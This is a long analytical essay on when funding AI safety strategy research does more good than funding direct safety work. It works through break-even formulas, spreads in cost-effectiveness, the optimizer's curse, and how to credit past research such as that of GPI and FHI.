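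Michael Dickens, a researcher commenting on Hazem's post, thought it would be more useful to compare safety careers with other work for the long-term future, since people who care about the long term are unlikely to think GiveWell's charities are the best alternative. Hazem agreed and gave himself a 20% chance of making that comparison. He suggested using the same calculator for pandemics and nuclear war, and acting on the results only if one career looked at least five times as good as another. That would be a high bar for strategy research, because in the example a return of 5 requires an uptake of 12.5% instead of 5%.

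Doubts about the average researcher may even favour strategy work. If only 200 of the 2,000 people in the field do useful work, and they cost about the same as the rest, money moved from the average researcher to one of the 200 does ten times as much good. In the example, that would raise the return from 2 to 36. But this depends on someone being able to identify the 200 and convince funders.

### When the rival grant is better than average

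The rule compares research with an average dollar of the money it might move, but a donor can usually find a direct grant that is better than average. If the best one available does k times as much good per dollar as the average, research has to return more than k. For example, research with a return of 2 does more good than an average grant, but less than a grant that is three times as good as average. Similarly, someone whose direct work would be three times as good as what the same money usually buys would do more good on a strategy project only if its return is above 3.

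The donor may also be able to fund the very work that the research would recommend. In that case k equals r, and dividing the return by r gives

M × u × t × (1 − 1/r) ÷ C.

In the example this comes to 1.33, so research is still slightly better. But 1 − 1/r is always less than 1, so research can't be the better choice unless it is expected to move more money than it costs. With an uptake of 1%, the $250,000 project moves only $200,000 in expectation. The donor would then do better to fund the recommended work directly, even if that work is a thousand times as good as the average.

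This case applies mainly to donors who already know the best option and want a report to persuade other people. If nobody knows the best option yet, the donor can't fund it without doing the research first, so k will be closer to 1. k could also be below 1, because a large funder that makes its best grants first will eventually reach grants that are worse than its average, and research then only has to beat those.

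The quality of a donor's alternatives depends partly on what the large funders have missed. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on increasing its impact and expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. A donor with time to investigate such projects may find direct grants well above the average, in which case strategy research would need a return well above 1 to be the better choice.

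### What the Global Priorities Institute had to achieve

One grant shows how small an improvement can be enough for strategy research to beat direct safety work. Open Philanthropy's grants database says it gave the Global Priorities Institute about $3.1 million over five years from February 2018, including a supplement in 2019. The money was for three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars.

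The institute's research was worth its grant if it made $311 million of spending 1% better, a gain of $3.1 million. Few funders could detect a 1% improvement. Moving $6.2 million to work that is 1.5 times as good would produce the same gain and is easier to picture. If the research had only a 10% chance of making spending 1% better, it would have to apply to $3.1 billion of spending to have the same expected value.

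In 2018, the institute's break-even sum of $311 million would have covered years of AI safety spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than the break-even sum.

The field as a whole has also grown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists the main funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears under more than one funder. The bulletin's $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 covers a wider set of grants than the funder's own figure of $351 million.

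Open Philanthropy made six grants to the institute, totaling about $17.6 million, the last in October 2023. To be worth that much, the institute's research would have to make $1.76 billion of spending 1% better. $1.76 billion is a little less than Manifund's total for 2026.

None of this is evidence that the Global Priorities Institute achieved such an improvement. The institute has closed, so it could affect spending in 2026 only through its earlier papers and the people it had influenced. *History of GPI* describes its mission as addressing deeply unresolved questions that matter for doing the most good. The institute also tried to get other academics to work on those questions. It wasn't trying to choose between AI safety grants, and much of its influence on funders may have been on how they divided money between causes, where the value of direct work doesn't cancel out.

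Because of the delay, the research also has to improve more spending to break even. At the 41% annual discount rate implied by the 2018 survey, a dollar spent in 2018 would be worth about $16 spent in 2026, so the earliest spending on the institute would have to make about 16 times as much of today's spending 1% more effective as it would without discounting.

The recent growth in funding is more relevant to new research. The $20 million in the example is about 12% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024, but only 2% of the 2026 total of $1 billion. If a project could influence 12% of the 2026 total and the other inputs stayed the same, it would return about 12 instead of 2. But the other inputs may well have changed, because a funder that spends more can also afford more of its own research. Coefficient Giving already has a team working out what to do if transformative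 AI arrives within a few years.

### Research that moves money the wrong way

So far the example assumes that the advice is right whenever the funder takes it. Suppose instead that it is right only 70% of the time, and that wrong advice moves the money to work half as good as before. Each dollar moved by wrong advice then loses 0.5, as much as right advice gains. This cuts the expected gain to 40% of its earlier value and the return from 2 to 0.8, so the donor should still prefer direct work even though the advice is usually right.

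Wrong advice could do more damage than this, because some safety work may be harmful. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive. In his view, even nonsense does harm by distracting people, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Dickens thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If wrong advice moves money to work that does as much harm per dollar as present work does good, each dollar moved goes from +1 to −1, a loss of 2. The researchers would then have to be right 90% of the time to break even, since the average gain per dollar moved would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, half the gain in the original example.

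If some present work is harmful, though, research that identifies it could be worth a lot. If a funder is paying for work that does half as much harm per dollar as average direct work does good, moving a dollar to average work gains 1.5 times the good that dollar does there, and the project in the example would return 6. The researchers would have to be right about which work does harm, but they wouldn't have to find an outstanding alternative.

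Another commenter pointed Hazem to the default settings for a small AI misalignment project in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. Under these settings, the project usually has no effect, but any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the project is worth 0.4 times as much as one whose effects are always good. Advice that raised the chance of a good effect from 70% to 80% would increase that value to 0.6, an effectiveness ratio of 1.5. Dickens told Hazem that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it, and thought that developing this theory mattered more than adjusting the model's inputs.

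## How much better the best use of money is than the usual one

Under the break-even rule, research on where to give is worth nothing if every grant does the same good per dollar, and its value rises with the effectiveness ratio.

The LessWrong post that called for holistic AI macrostrategy assumes that the best AI interventions are, in expectation, more than 100 times as effective as the median one. Partly for this reason, its author thinks one more macrostrategy researcher is probably worth more than one more technical safety researcher.

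The author offers no data for that figure. The author starts from the belief, common among effective altruists, that causes differ enormously in value, and assumes that interventions within AI differ somewhat less. The author also argues that possible futures differ hugely in value. If a superintelligent AI controls the future, most of the value may lie in the few futures where its values are almost exactly right. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, a comfortable world that never expands beyond Earth would be worth very little compared with one that fills space with flourishing beings. This would make some goals far more valuable than others, but a funder would still need to know whether any project can achieve them at a reasonable cost.

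### Evidence from fields with data

Much of the belief that interventions differ greatly in cost-effectiveness comes from data on health. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed about 100 health interventions in poor countries and found that the best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as the worst. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) checked whether other datasets had the same pattern. The table compares the average of the top 2.5% of interventions with the median and the mean. The US rows leave out programmes that did harm.

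| Field | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries | 52 | 11 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
| Schooling in poorer countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| US social programmes | 68 | 16 |
| US school education only | 21 | 6 |
| US criminal justice only | 4 | 3 |

(The criminal justice ratios follow from the averages that 80,000 Hours gives. Its own printed ratios are slightly higher and don't match them.)

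The ratio depends heavily on whether the baseline is the median or the mean. A few excellent interventions pull the mean well above the median, and a funder who picks at random can expect the mean. In UK public health, an intervention 120 times as good as the median is 15 times as good as the mean. If AI safety is similar, the LessWrong post's factor of 100 implies an effectiveness ratio of perhaps 15 for a funder who now chooses at random.

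The last two rows each cover a single field within US social policy, and both have less spread than the full set. This is a reason to expect smaller gaps within AI safety than between AI safety and other causes.

All these figures describe past results, which can differ much more than the expected results did beforehand. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the results differ enormously, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Errors in the estimates also add to the spread. Bed nets ranked eighth in Ord's data, but by 2022 GiveWell's estimate of their cost-effectiveness was about 15 times lower. 80,000 Hours attributes most of the drop to errors in the original figure, and the rest to donors having used up the best opportunities.

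After allowing for such problems, its guess is that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. When it includes work that is hard to measure, such as research and lobbying, it puts the best options at about 10 times the mean, and perhaps as much as 100 times. In the survey for *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), the median answer from experts on global poverty was that the best charity is 100 times as cost-effective as the average one, but the question didn't specify whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

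Almost all AI safety work is hard to measure, so the gaps between options may be wide. But researchers will also find it harder to tell which options are good.

### Tomasik's case for smaller gaps

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued against very large ratios in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014). He suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and those within one field by less than about 5 times. He compares the size of their effects, whether good or bad, and leaves out roughly the worse half of registered charities.

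His main argument is that indirect effects usually narrow the gap between charities. Suppose charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar through its main work and charity B does 1. Each also has three indirect effects, worth 10, 40 and −20 units for A, and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. Very few charities are outstanding at everything, so the ratio on a charity's best measure usually overstates the overall ratio.

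The same thing can happen with AI safety grants. Suppose one grant does 10 units of good per dollar through its research and another does 1, and both do a further 4 by training people who go on to other useful work. Counting the training lowers the ratio of their value per dollar from 10 to 2.8. Moving a dollar from the weaker grant to the stronger one still adds 9 units, but a dollar of the weaker work is worth 5 units instead of 1, so the gain is equivalent to $1.80 of present direct work instead of $9.

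People also move between causes. If 5% of the people a weak cause attracts later move to a strong one, recruiting for the weak cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the strong one, even if the weak cause achieves nothing itself. Tomasik acknowledges that people may also move the other way, in which case the weak cause could do harm.

Tomasik is also sceptical of groups that try to direct other people's donations, and doubts that a good one is more than about five times as cost-effective as a good ordinary charity in the same cause. He had fundraisers and promoters of giving in mind, but strategy research works similarly. If the same limit applies to it, a return much above 5 should make a donor suspicious.

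Tomasik's argument about uncertainty matters less for the effectiveness ratio. Each new consideration makes a charity's total effect more uncertain, and with enough uncertainty, the ratio between two charities' true effects will probably be smaller than the ratio between today's estimates. But he points out that a donor who has to choose now should still go by expected value. If one charity has an expected value of 1,000 and another of 0, further study will probably move the second away from zero, but it is as likely to reveal harm as benefit.

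Uncertainty that affects all the options can leave the ratios between their expected values unchanged or bring them closer to 1. Doubt about whether AI companies will adopt any safety technique at all may reduce the expected value of every technique by the same proportion, leaving the ratios the same. If the uncertainty is about a side benefit that every grant has, such as training, a higher estimate of that benefit brings all the ratios closer to 1.

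### Do the effects add or multiply?

*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a direct reply to Tomasik, argues that a charity's strengths multiply. Its author simulated charities with ten qualities, each scored at random from 0 to 10. When the scores were added, the totals clustered around 50, but when they were multiplied, the charities differed by many orders of magnitude. The author also argues that if total impact is the direct effect times the indirect effect, a charity with 1,000 times the direct effect has 1,000 times the expected total. (This holds if the two are independent and the charities have the same expected indirect effect. The post appeals only to the linearity of expectations, which isn't enough.)

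In the comments, Tomasik accepted that an organisation's own abilities multiply, since one team can be twice as clever or hard-working as another. But he argued that no charity can double the amount of peace in the world. Each makes small changes to many things, and the effects of small changes roughly add rather than multiply. He also thought that exceptionally able people would usually have funding already. The author doubted that donors were so efficient, and replied that handing out twice as many bed nets should double the indirect benefits too. Tomasik answered that training, publicity and the like don't differ by a factor of 1,000 between health charities.

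Both are probably right about some of the value of AI safety work. The value of a safety technique depends on how well it works multiplied by how widely companies use it, so a few techniques could be worth far more than the rest. Training a young researcher mostly adds a separate amount of value, whether or not the technique succeeds. A funder who thinks most grants do good by bringing people into the field should therefore expect a lower effectiveness ratio than one who thinks the research results matter most.

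Eight years later, Tomasik still thought his essay basically correct. But he added that charities could differ by more than he had suggested if a small group will have far more influence over the future than the rest of society, and donors can identify that group in advance. Someone who expects a handful of AI companies to determine the outcome therefore has a reason to expect larger differences between charities, unless the group is already so well known that everyone is trying to influence it.

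### How leaders rated four funds

For its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how large a donation to each of three other funds would be as valuable as $1,000 to the EA Community Fund. It also asked the same question of 13 people working on animal welfare or global poverty, two of whom felt unable to judge the Long-Term Future Fund. In the table, a dollar to the Community Fund has a value of 100.

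| Fund | Leaders' median | Leaders' 10th to 90th percentile | Animal and poverty staff's median | Staff's full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 16–283 | 100 | 10–1,000 |
| EA Community | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 3–107 | 133 | 10–1,000 |
| Global Development | 5 | 1–63 | 33 | 1–500 |

The two groups disagree about which fund money should move to. By the leaders' medians, a dollar does about 17 times as much good in the Long-Term Future Fund as in the Animal Welfare Fund, but by the other group's medians it does three quarters as much.

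Neither group is neutral, because people tend to take jobs in the causes they rate highly, and the leaders included more people working on the long-term future than on poverty. Giving each organisation one vote made little difference to the leaders' results. When 80,000 Hours pooled the two groups, the medians were 100 for the Long-Term Future Fund, 23 for animals and 10 for global development. This reduced the widest gap from 33 times to 10 times.

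These are opinions about causes, and none of the respondents had measured the value of the long-term fund. They are still more moderate than some of the rhetoric. 80,000 Hours itself thinks causes often differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but even the leaders' largest gap was a factor of 33.

Opinions about options within AI safety are no more settled. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 13 technical academics or 32.5 good video explainers. One commenter thought this absurdly undervalued the US government. Another would probably have chosen the explainers after reading the survey's definition of a five-point improvement. A third guessed that, among researchers who fitted one of the survey's descriptions, the best might have more than 10,000 times the impact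 of the worst.

### Choosing between ten options

A funder benefits from large differences between options only if it can tell which are better. Suppose it can choose among ten kinds of safety work whose effectiveness follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of effectiveness follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of such options are between 0.37 and 2.7 times as effective as the median. A standard deviation of 1 is near the low end of those in 80,000 Hours' datasets, which range from about 0.9 to 2.6. But those figures include measurement error, which, as *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* points out, makes the differences look more extreme than they are.

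If the funder knows exactly how good all ten options are and chooses the best, it does on average about 3.4 times as much good as it would by choosing at random. If it has only estimates, and half of the variance in their logarithms is noise, it does about 2.5 times as much good by choosing the option with the highest estimate as by choosing at random. The table gives the corresponding results for narrower and wider spreads, as multiples of the average option.

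| Standard deviation of log effectiveness | Best option, with perfect knowledge | Option with the highest estimate: true value | Option with the highest estimate: estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

If none of the options does harm, choosing the best of ten is on average at most ten times as good as picking one at random, however much they differ in value. A hundredfold gain would require at least 100 options, with nearly all the value in one of them.

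In every row, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate. In the middle row, the funder expects 4.8 times the average and gets 2.5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of ten is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, described in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal warns that the problem generally gets worse as the estimates become more uncertain.

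The curse also inflates estimates of what research is worth. Suppose the $250,000 project from the break-even example moves an expected $1 million from a random mix of the ten options to the one with the highest estimate. The project's return appears to be about 15 at an effectiveness ratio of 4.8, but it is 6 at the true ratio of 2.5.

GiveWell (2011) recommended adjusting rough estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the middle row of the table, an estimate of 10 times the average shrinks to about 4 times, and an estimate of 100 times shrinks to about 13. The adjustment can also change which option looks best. An option estimated at 10 times the average from careful evidence is a better choice than one estimated at 20 times from a rough guess, because the rough estimate shrinks to about 6. According to *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness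 Models*, GiveWell in practice mostly makes sceptical adjustments to the main inputs of its models.

Estimates for AI safety can be very rough. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) started with videos because viewing figures and costs were the easiest data to get. They estimated the minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. One creator, Michaël Trazzi, scored 18. He replied that they had underestimated the time people spent watching his videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs by a factor of three, and that his score should be 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting Trazzi's unpaid time, which would bring the score back down to about 120. Good channels scored 150 to 300, so Trazzi's work looks poor, respectable or exceptional depending on which corrections are accepted.

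### When the money already goes to good options

Most funders do better than the random choice used as the comparison so far. If a funder can already tell the better five options from the worse five and divides its money equally among the better five, it gets about 1.65 times the average. The best option is then only 2.1 times as good as the funder's current spending, rather than 3.4 times.

Suppose the funder already has the noisy estimates and follows them, and so gets 2.5 times the average. Research that removed all the remaining noise would raise this to 3.4, an effectiveness ratio of 1.35, and the $250,000 project would return 1.4. Removing half of the noise, measured by its variance, is more realistic, but it would improve the funder's choice by only 12%. The return would then be 0.5, so the money would do more good as direct work.

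Strategy researchers can also look for options that the funder hasn't considered. If they found ten more, with the same spread and equally noisy estimates, the funder's best choice would rise from 2.5 to 3.1 times the average. This 24% improvement is twice the gain from halving the noise, and the project would roughly break even. But this assumes that the new options are as good on average as the old ones. If other funders have already taken the best of them, as international agencies have with most of the cheapest vaccinations, a longer list will help much less.

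## Whether decision-makers act on the research, and what would have happened without it

The example with ten options assumed that a funder moves its money to whichever option looks best. Often research has no such effect, and a funder that does change course might have done so anyway. The $250,000 project in the break-even example had a 5% chance of changing a funder's mind one year sooner, but those numbers were made up. Estimating real ones would require a record of what past research changed. Supporters of strategy research say there is such a record, but much of their evidence is only that an idea came before a decision.

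### From a paper to a decision

In guidance for applicants to one of its fellowships, the Global Priorities Institute described two ways its papers might do good. A paper can reach decision-makers directly, whatever other academics think of it, or it can lead other academics to work on a question, and their work may change decisions later. The institute assessed the two separately because academic prestige is critically important for the second route but in itself irrelevant to the first. A survey article or an encyclopedia entry might bring many academics into a field without containing much that a funder could use.

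The institute also distinguished between informing people who already try to do as much good as possible and recruiting more of them. It concentrated on informing them, partly because it thought this would also attract newcomers, since a rigorous body of thought makes the effort look more sensible to outsiders. A paper written to recruit people may not help anyone make decisions.

Advising a funder is the shortest route from research to a decision, and policy work is harder to judge. The Global Priorities Project, a small group in Oxford, tried both in 2014. Grace's *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* records that the group had access to moderately senior officials and showed several people in policy a draft report on new technological risks. One of them asked for a stack of printed copies to hand out at the office. The request was a sign of interest,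 but it didn't show whether any policy would change. The project soon put less of its time into policy to experiment with other things.

Cotton-Barratt, its lead researcher, thought that better methods of setting priorities might matter more than any recommendation the project could make in the near term, because other people would use them later. He was slightly more optimistic about helping people who already spent their money quite well to spend it better than about discovering excellent new interventions. He also suggested getting people who think well about priorities into jobs at foundations.

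80,000 Hours expects much of today's macrostrategy research to influence decisions less directly, through grantmakers, people building the field and nonprofit founders. It hopes these groups' priorities will eventually reach governments and AI companies. It concedes that a macrostrategy researcher will probably be less involved in policy circles than an AI governance researcher and have less say over the technology than a safety researcher at a major AI company.

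Each step on this route lowers the chance of success. If a paper has a 30% chance of persuading the AI safety community, and the community then has a 30% chance of persuading a given grantmaker, the paper has a 9% chance of persuading that grantmaker by this route. But the community talks to many grantmakers, so the paper could still move more money in expectation than a report written for one of them. That money would be much harder to trace back to the paper.

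### The record that 80,000 Hours claims

80,000 Hours says in its 2026 career profile that macrostrategy research has a track record of influence, and gives several examples. The profile encourages people to enter the field, so it isn't a neutral assessment.

One example is AI welfare. 80,000 Hours credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and notes that AI welfare is now on the agenda at Anthropic. The publication dates are consistent with this. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom published a paper on brain duplication and degrees of consciousness in 2006, and he and Shulman published a set of propositions about digital minds in 2022. The institute also lists a 2023 paper by Patrick Butlin and colleagues that applied the science of consciousness to AI.

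The evidence that these papers influenced the company is weak, because 80,000 Hours doesn't describe anyone at Anthropic reading them and acting on them. An account from whoever first proposed the work there, or an internal document that cited the papers, would be much stronger evidence than the order of events. Even without the papers, somebody at an AI company would probably have raised the question once millions of people were talking to chatbots that could discuss their own feelings. The earlier research may still have brought the work forward by several years and made it better.

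80,000 Hours also says that the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to emphasise the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems. This is doubtful. The Future of Humanity Institute's list of papers includes Bostrom's *Astronomical waste* (2003), on the cost of delaying technological development, and economists had been arguing about the weight of future people's interests for much longer. Daniel (2020), *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked EA Forum users for examples of recent progress, and several replies discussed this older work. Frank Ramsey developed the basic theory of how much to save for the future in 1928. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare by only 0.1% a year merely because it comes later, and so favoured enormous investments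 in the climate.

However, there is good evidence that the idea spread. In 2019, leaders of the effective altruism movement wanted 54.3% of its resources to go to the long-term future, and they probably wouldn't have chosen that figure without decades of argument about future generations. MacAskill and Ord deserve some of the credit, even if they didn't have the idea first.

80,000 Hours credits researchers like Yew-Kwang Ng, an economics professor at Monash University in Australia, with starting the field of wild animal welfare. This is some evidence that someone who asks unusual questions can start a field. It is weaker evidence about what a new hire at a dedicated strategy group would add, since Ng was an academic economist. A donor also can't infer from the field's existence how many animals are better off.

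The example closest to current funding decisions is the growing list of AI risks that people work on. 80,000 Hours says that macrostrategy research partly motivated this growth, and mentions efforts to stop people using AI to engineer pandemics and to measure how far AI is disempowering people. But events could have had the same effect. 80,000 Hours also mentions sophisticated cyberattacks that people have carried out with AI, and a funder who reads about one of those can see the danger without macrostrategy research. By November 2020, Daniel regarded the wider range of AI concerns as one of three main developments since 2015, but found it unclear how far macrostrategy research in a narrow sense had caused any of them.

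80,000 Hours reports in a footnote that the office of the UN Secretary-General invited Ord to advise it after he wrote *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He then contributed to a major UN report that recommended AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks and a lab to monitor long-term issues.

The invitation is better evidence than a matching date, because the UN approached a particular researcher about the subject of his book. But the proposals, which 80,000 Hours describes as in keeping with many of Ord's ideas, would fit those ideas even if other contributors had suggested them. A report's recommendations also have no effect until governments adopt them. The Decoder writes that the Future of Humanity Institute advised the UN and the British Parliament too, but its article seems to draw on the institute's own final report, so it adds little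 independent support.

The same footnote gives a much less encouraging example, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted imminent global famine. Several governments took action against overpopulation. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth, many Indian states required people to be sterilised to get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours considers the fears wildly overblown, and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

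The evidence that Ehrlich's book caused these policies is like the evidence in the case of AI welfare at Anthropic, in that the idea came before the action. Anyone who counts the successes on that basis should also count this failure, which would outweigh a great many successful reports. A stricter standard would exclude the failure, but also most of the successes.

### A request for more specific results

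Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued in *A case for strategy research* that people trying to reduce existential risk should give strategy research a higher priority than any other kind of research. They wrote the post for Convergence, a new organisation that planned to do strategy research. As evidence that strategy research could be valuable, they cited the earlier realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks.

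A reader on the EA Forum, apparently Max Daniel, was significantly less optimistic about what more strategy research could achieve. Groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute had already put considerable resources into it, and he would have expected to be able to name more examples of valuable work from the previous five years if its marginal value were high. He accepted that earlier research had produced some valuable insights, such as that humanity's own activities pose a much higher existential risk than nature does. He believed that many more considerations of this importance existed, but doubted that researchers could reliably find them by the same methods.

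Some work did tend to excite him, such as research that immediately helped Open Philanthropy decide how to allocate its funding and questions tied directly to carrying out a plan. He was also keen on a set of "easy wins", such as better data on spending on AI, a list of AI milestones for forecasters and interviews with US officials about their understanding of the technology. He thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects whose answers he would pay significant amounts for. But he doubted the value of outside researchers "sitting at their desks" and considering in the abstract how to divide resources between existential risks. In his view, reducing uncertainty about strategy would usually look more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton working out his theory of mechanics.

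The authors agreed that strategy research without any data or practical detail was of little use, but thought a modest amount of such information could support a lot of valuable work. Kristoffersson was somewhat optimistic that outside researchers could answer smaller questions that would inform a funder's allocation. He also argued that research had created the field of existential risk reduction, and that the field needed more research of that kind. Rozendal was about to spend a summer on almost exactly the question the reader thought unpromising, and hoped the results would convince the reader.

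The reader replied that the two sides were making different predictions, and that the authors could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted this, but added that foundational research might need time to produce results.

A lack of visible results should lower a donor's estimate less if such results were unlikely to appear anyway. Suppose a donor thinks the marginal value of strategy research is equally likely to be high or low, and that the probability of a clear success within five years is 60% if it is high and 20% if it is low. If no success appears in that time, the probability that the value is high falls from 50% to 33%. If ideas take so long to gain recognition that both probabilities of success are halved, it falls only to 44%.

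Long delays seem common. In the replies to Daniel's 2020 question, Cotton-Barratt described how an idea might begin as a joke, become a serious suggestion and then a weak blog post, and become widely accepted only after someone else had written it up properly. He thought this might often take several years. Daniel mentioned a study of nearly 25 million scientific papers from the past century, which found that every field had some papers whose importance long went unrecognised. One of its examples is a 1958 paper on artificial neural networks.

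Daniel asked for major new insights that researchers had found since 2015, on the scale of the idea that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution and might not turn out well by default. Tobias Baumann answered that there hadn't been any, but still thought the research was valuable because it had produced many smaller insights and had refined and spread older ideas. Stefan Schubert suggested that the early researchers might have been so good that they found most of the major insights quickly. That would be to their credit, but it wouldn't make the next hire any more valuable.

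Daniel later agreed that no single discovery met his standard, and accepted that the standard might be unreasonable, since progress in any field consists mostly of small improvements on earlier ideas. He still lowered his estimate of the value of further research, but not by much. Another participant thought that merely popularising ideas probably didn't require full-time researchers, but that sorting the few important ideas from many plausible ones probably did.

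The 2026 record only partly answers the original complaint. Concern for future generations and the first papers on digital minds predate 2015. Ord's work with the UN and the wider range of AI risks are more recent, but it is hardest to say what the research changed in those cases. Rozendal and colleagues had themselves warned that it is difficult to trace the consequences of a particular strategy project, even after it is finished. This weakens the complaint, because valuable research might leave no visible trace. But it also means supporters can't cite a strong record as a reason to fund more research.

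They also raised the possibility that enough good strategic advice already exists but too few people are willing and able to act on it. In that case, they wrote, the money would do more good if spent on lobbying influential people or helping people with good judgement gain influence.

### Two years sooner, or never

Even when a paper is proven to have influenced a decision, how much credit it deserves depends on when somebody else would have produced the same idea. Patient philanthropy, the view that some donors should invest their money and give it away later, is a good example because the participants in Daniel's discussion argued about who had thought of it first.

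Baumann considered recent work on the subject a significant contribution, but noted that the economist Robin Hanson had written about the idea in 2011 and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably put it into practice in 1790. Another participant credited Phil Trammell with a new argument that, because most people care too little about the future, a donor who cares equally about all times should compensate by waiting. Shulman said people had been discussing this since before effective altruism began, and recalled private conversations between 2008 and 2012. Cotton-Barratt remembered Paul Christiano making a similar point at a weekend event in about 2014. Trammell replied that Hanson's published argument was different, and asked anyone with unpublished insights to post them so that others wouldn't have to rediscover them.

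People could use the idea more easily once somebody had written it up well, whoever had it first. Daniel named the theory of patient philanthropy as another of the three main developments since 2015. He also mentioned a practical step, a report by the charity Founders Pledge on whether to set up a long-term fund.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a fund opens because of Trammell's paper and does $5 million worth of good a year for 20 years, or $100 million in total. If nobody else would ever have written the paper, its counterfactual value is $100 million. If someone else would have written an equally good one two years later, and the fund would have opened two years later but closed on the same date, the value is only $10 million.

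People had discussed the idea privately for years without publishing a full account, which suggests that no one else was about to publish one. But so many people had already thought of it that it seems unlikely it would never have been published. A donor who gives a 90% chance to the two-year delay and a 10% chance to the idea never being published should value the paper at $19 million, more than half of which comes from the second case.

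The comparison also depends on the discount rate. At the 41% a year implied by the 2018 leaders' answers, the fund's first two years are worth about $8.5 million and all 20 years about $17 million, so the paper that nobody else would have written is only twice as valuable as the one that arrived two years early, instead of ten times as valuable.

### Counting the same impact more than once

Suppose that, besides the paper, the fund needs an organisation to run it and a donor to pay for it, and that neither the organisation nor the donor could be replaced. The table gives the counterfactual and Shapley values of all three in millions of dollars, without discounting. The Shapley value is the average of what each one adds across all the orders in which the three could have joined, and the three Shapley values always add up to the total value.

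| | Counterfactual, no other author | Shapley, no other author | Counterfactual, other author in two years | Shapley, other author in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the paper | 100 | 33.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Organisation | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 48.3 |
| Donor | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 48.3 |
| Sum | 300 | 100 | 210 | 100 |

If there is no other author, each of the three can truthfully say that $100 million of good would not have happened without them. Adding up these claims gives $300 million, three times what the fund achieved. Crediting each contributor with the full amount can make a bad investment look good. If each had used $40 million of resources, each would appear to have produced 2.5 times what it used, but together they would have spent $120 million to produce $100 million of value.

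Each of the three can reasonably consider the full $100 million. An author who knows that the organisation and the donor are ready to act should count all of it when deciding whether to write the paper. But it is a mistake to add up the claims, or to fund all three because of the same result. A foundation that supports the researchers, the organisation they advise and the fund itself can easily make this mistake.

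Strategy research is especially prone to this problem because many people and institutions helped develop its best-known ideas. The Future of Humanity Institute says it was involved in the germination of existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism, AI alignment and AI governance, among others. "Involved in" leaves room for other contributors, but summaries are often less careful. The subtitle of Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, but Bostrom's paper on it came out in 2002, three years before the institute existed. A donor who gave the institute full credit for the money now spent on existential risk, and then gave Bostrom, Ord and 80,000 Hours full credit too, would count that money four times.

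### What funders say about their decisions

Funders can say better than researchers what changed their minds, though they may not know what they would have done otherwise. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy answered follow-up questions to Daniel's post, which another user published in February 2021. She listed several kinds of progress since 2015, including better analysis of when advanced AI might arrive, descriptions of AI risks beyond the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and more quantitative debates about whether to give now or later. She wrote that none had provided definitive answers, but all felt useful to her in trying to decide where Open Philanthropy's money should go.

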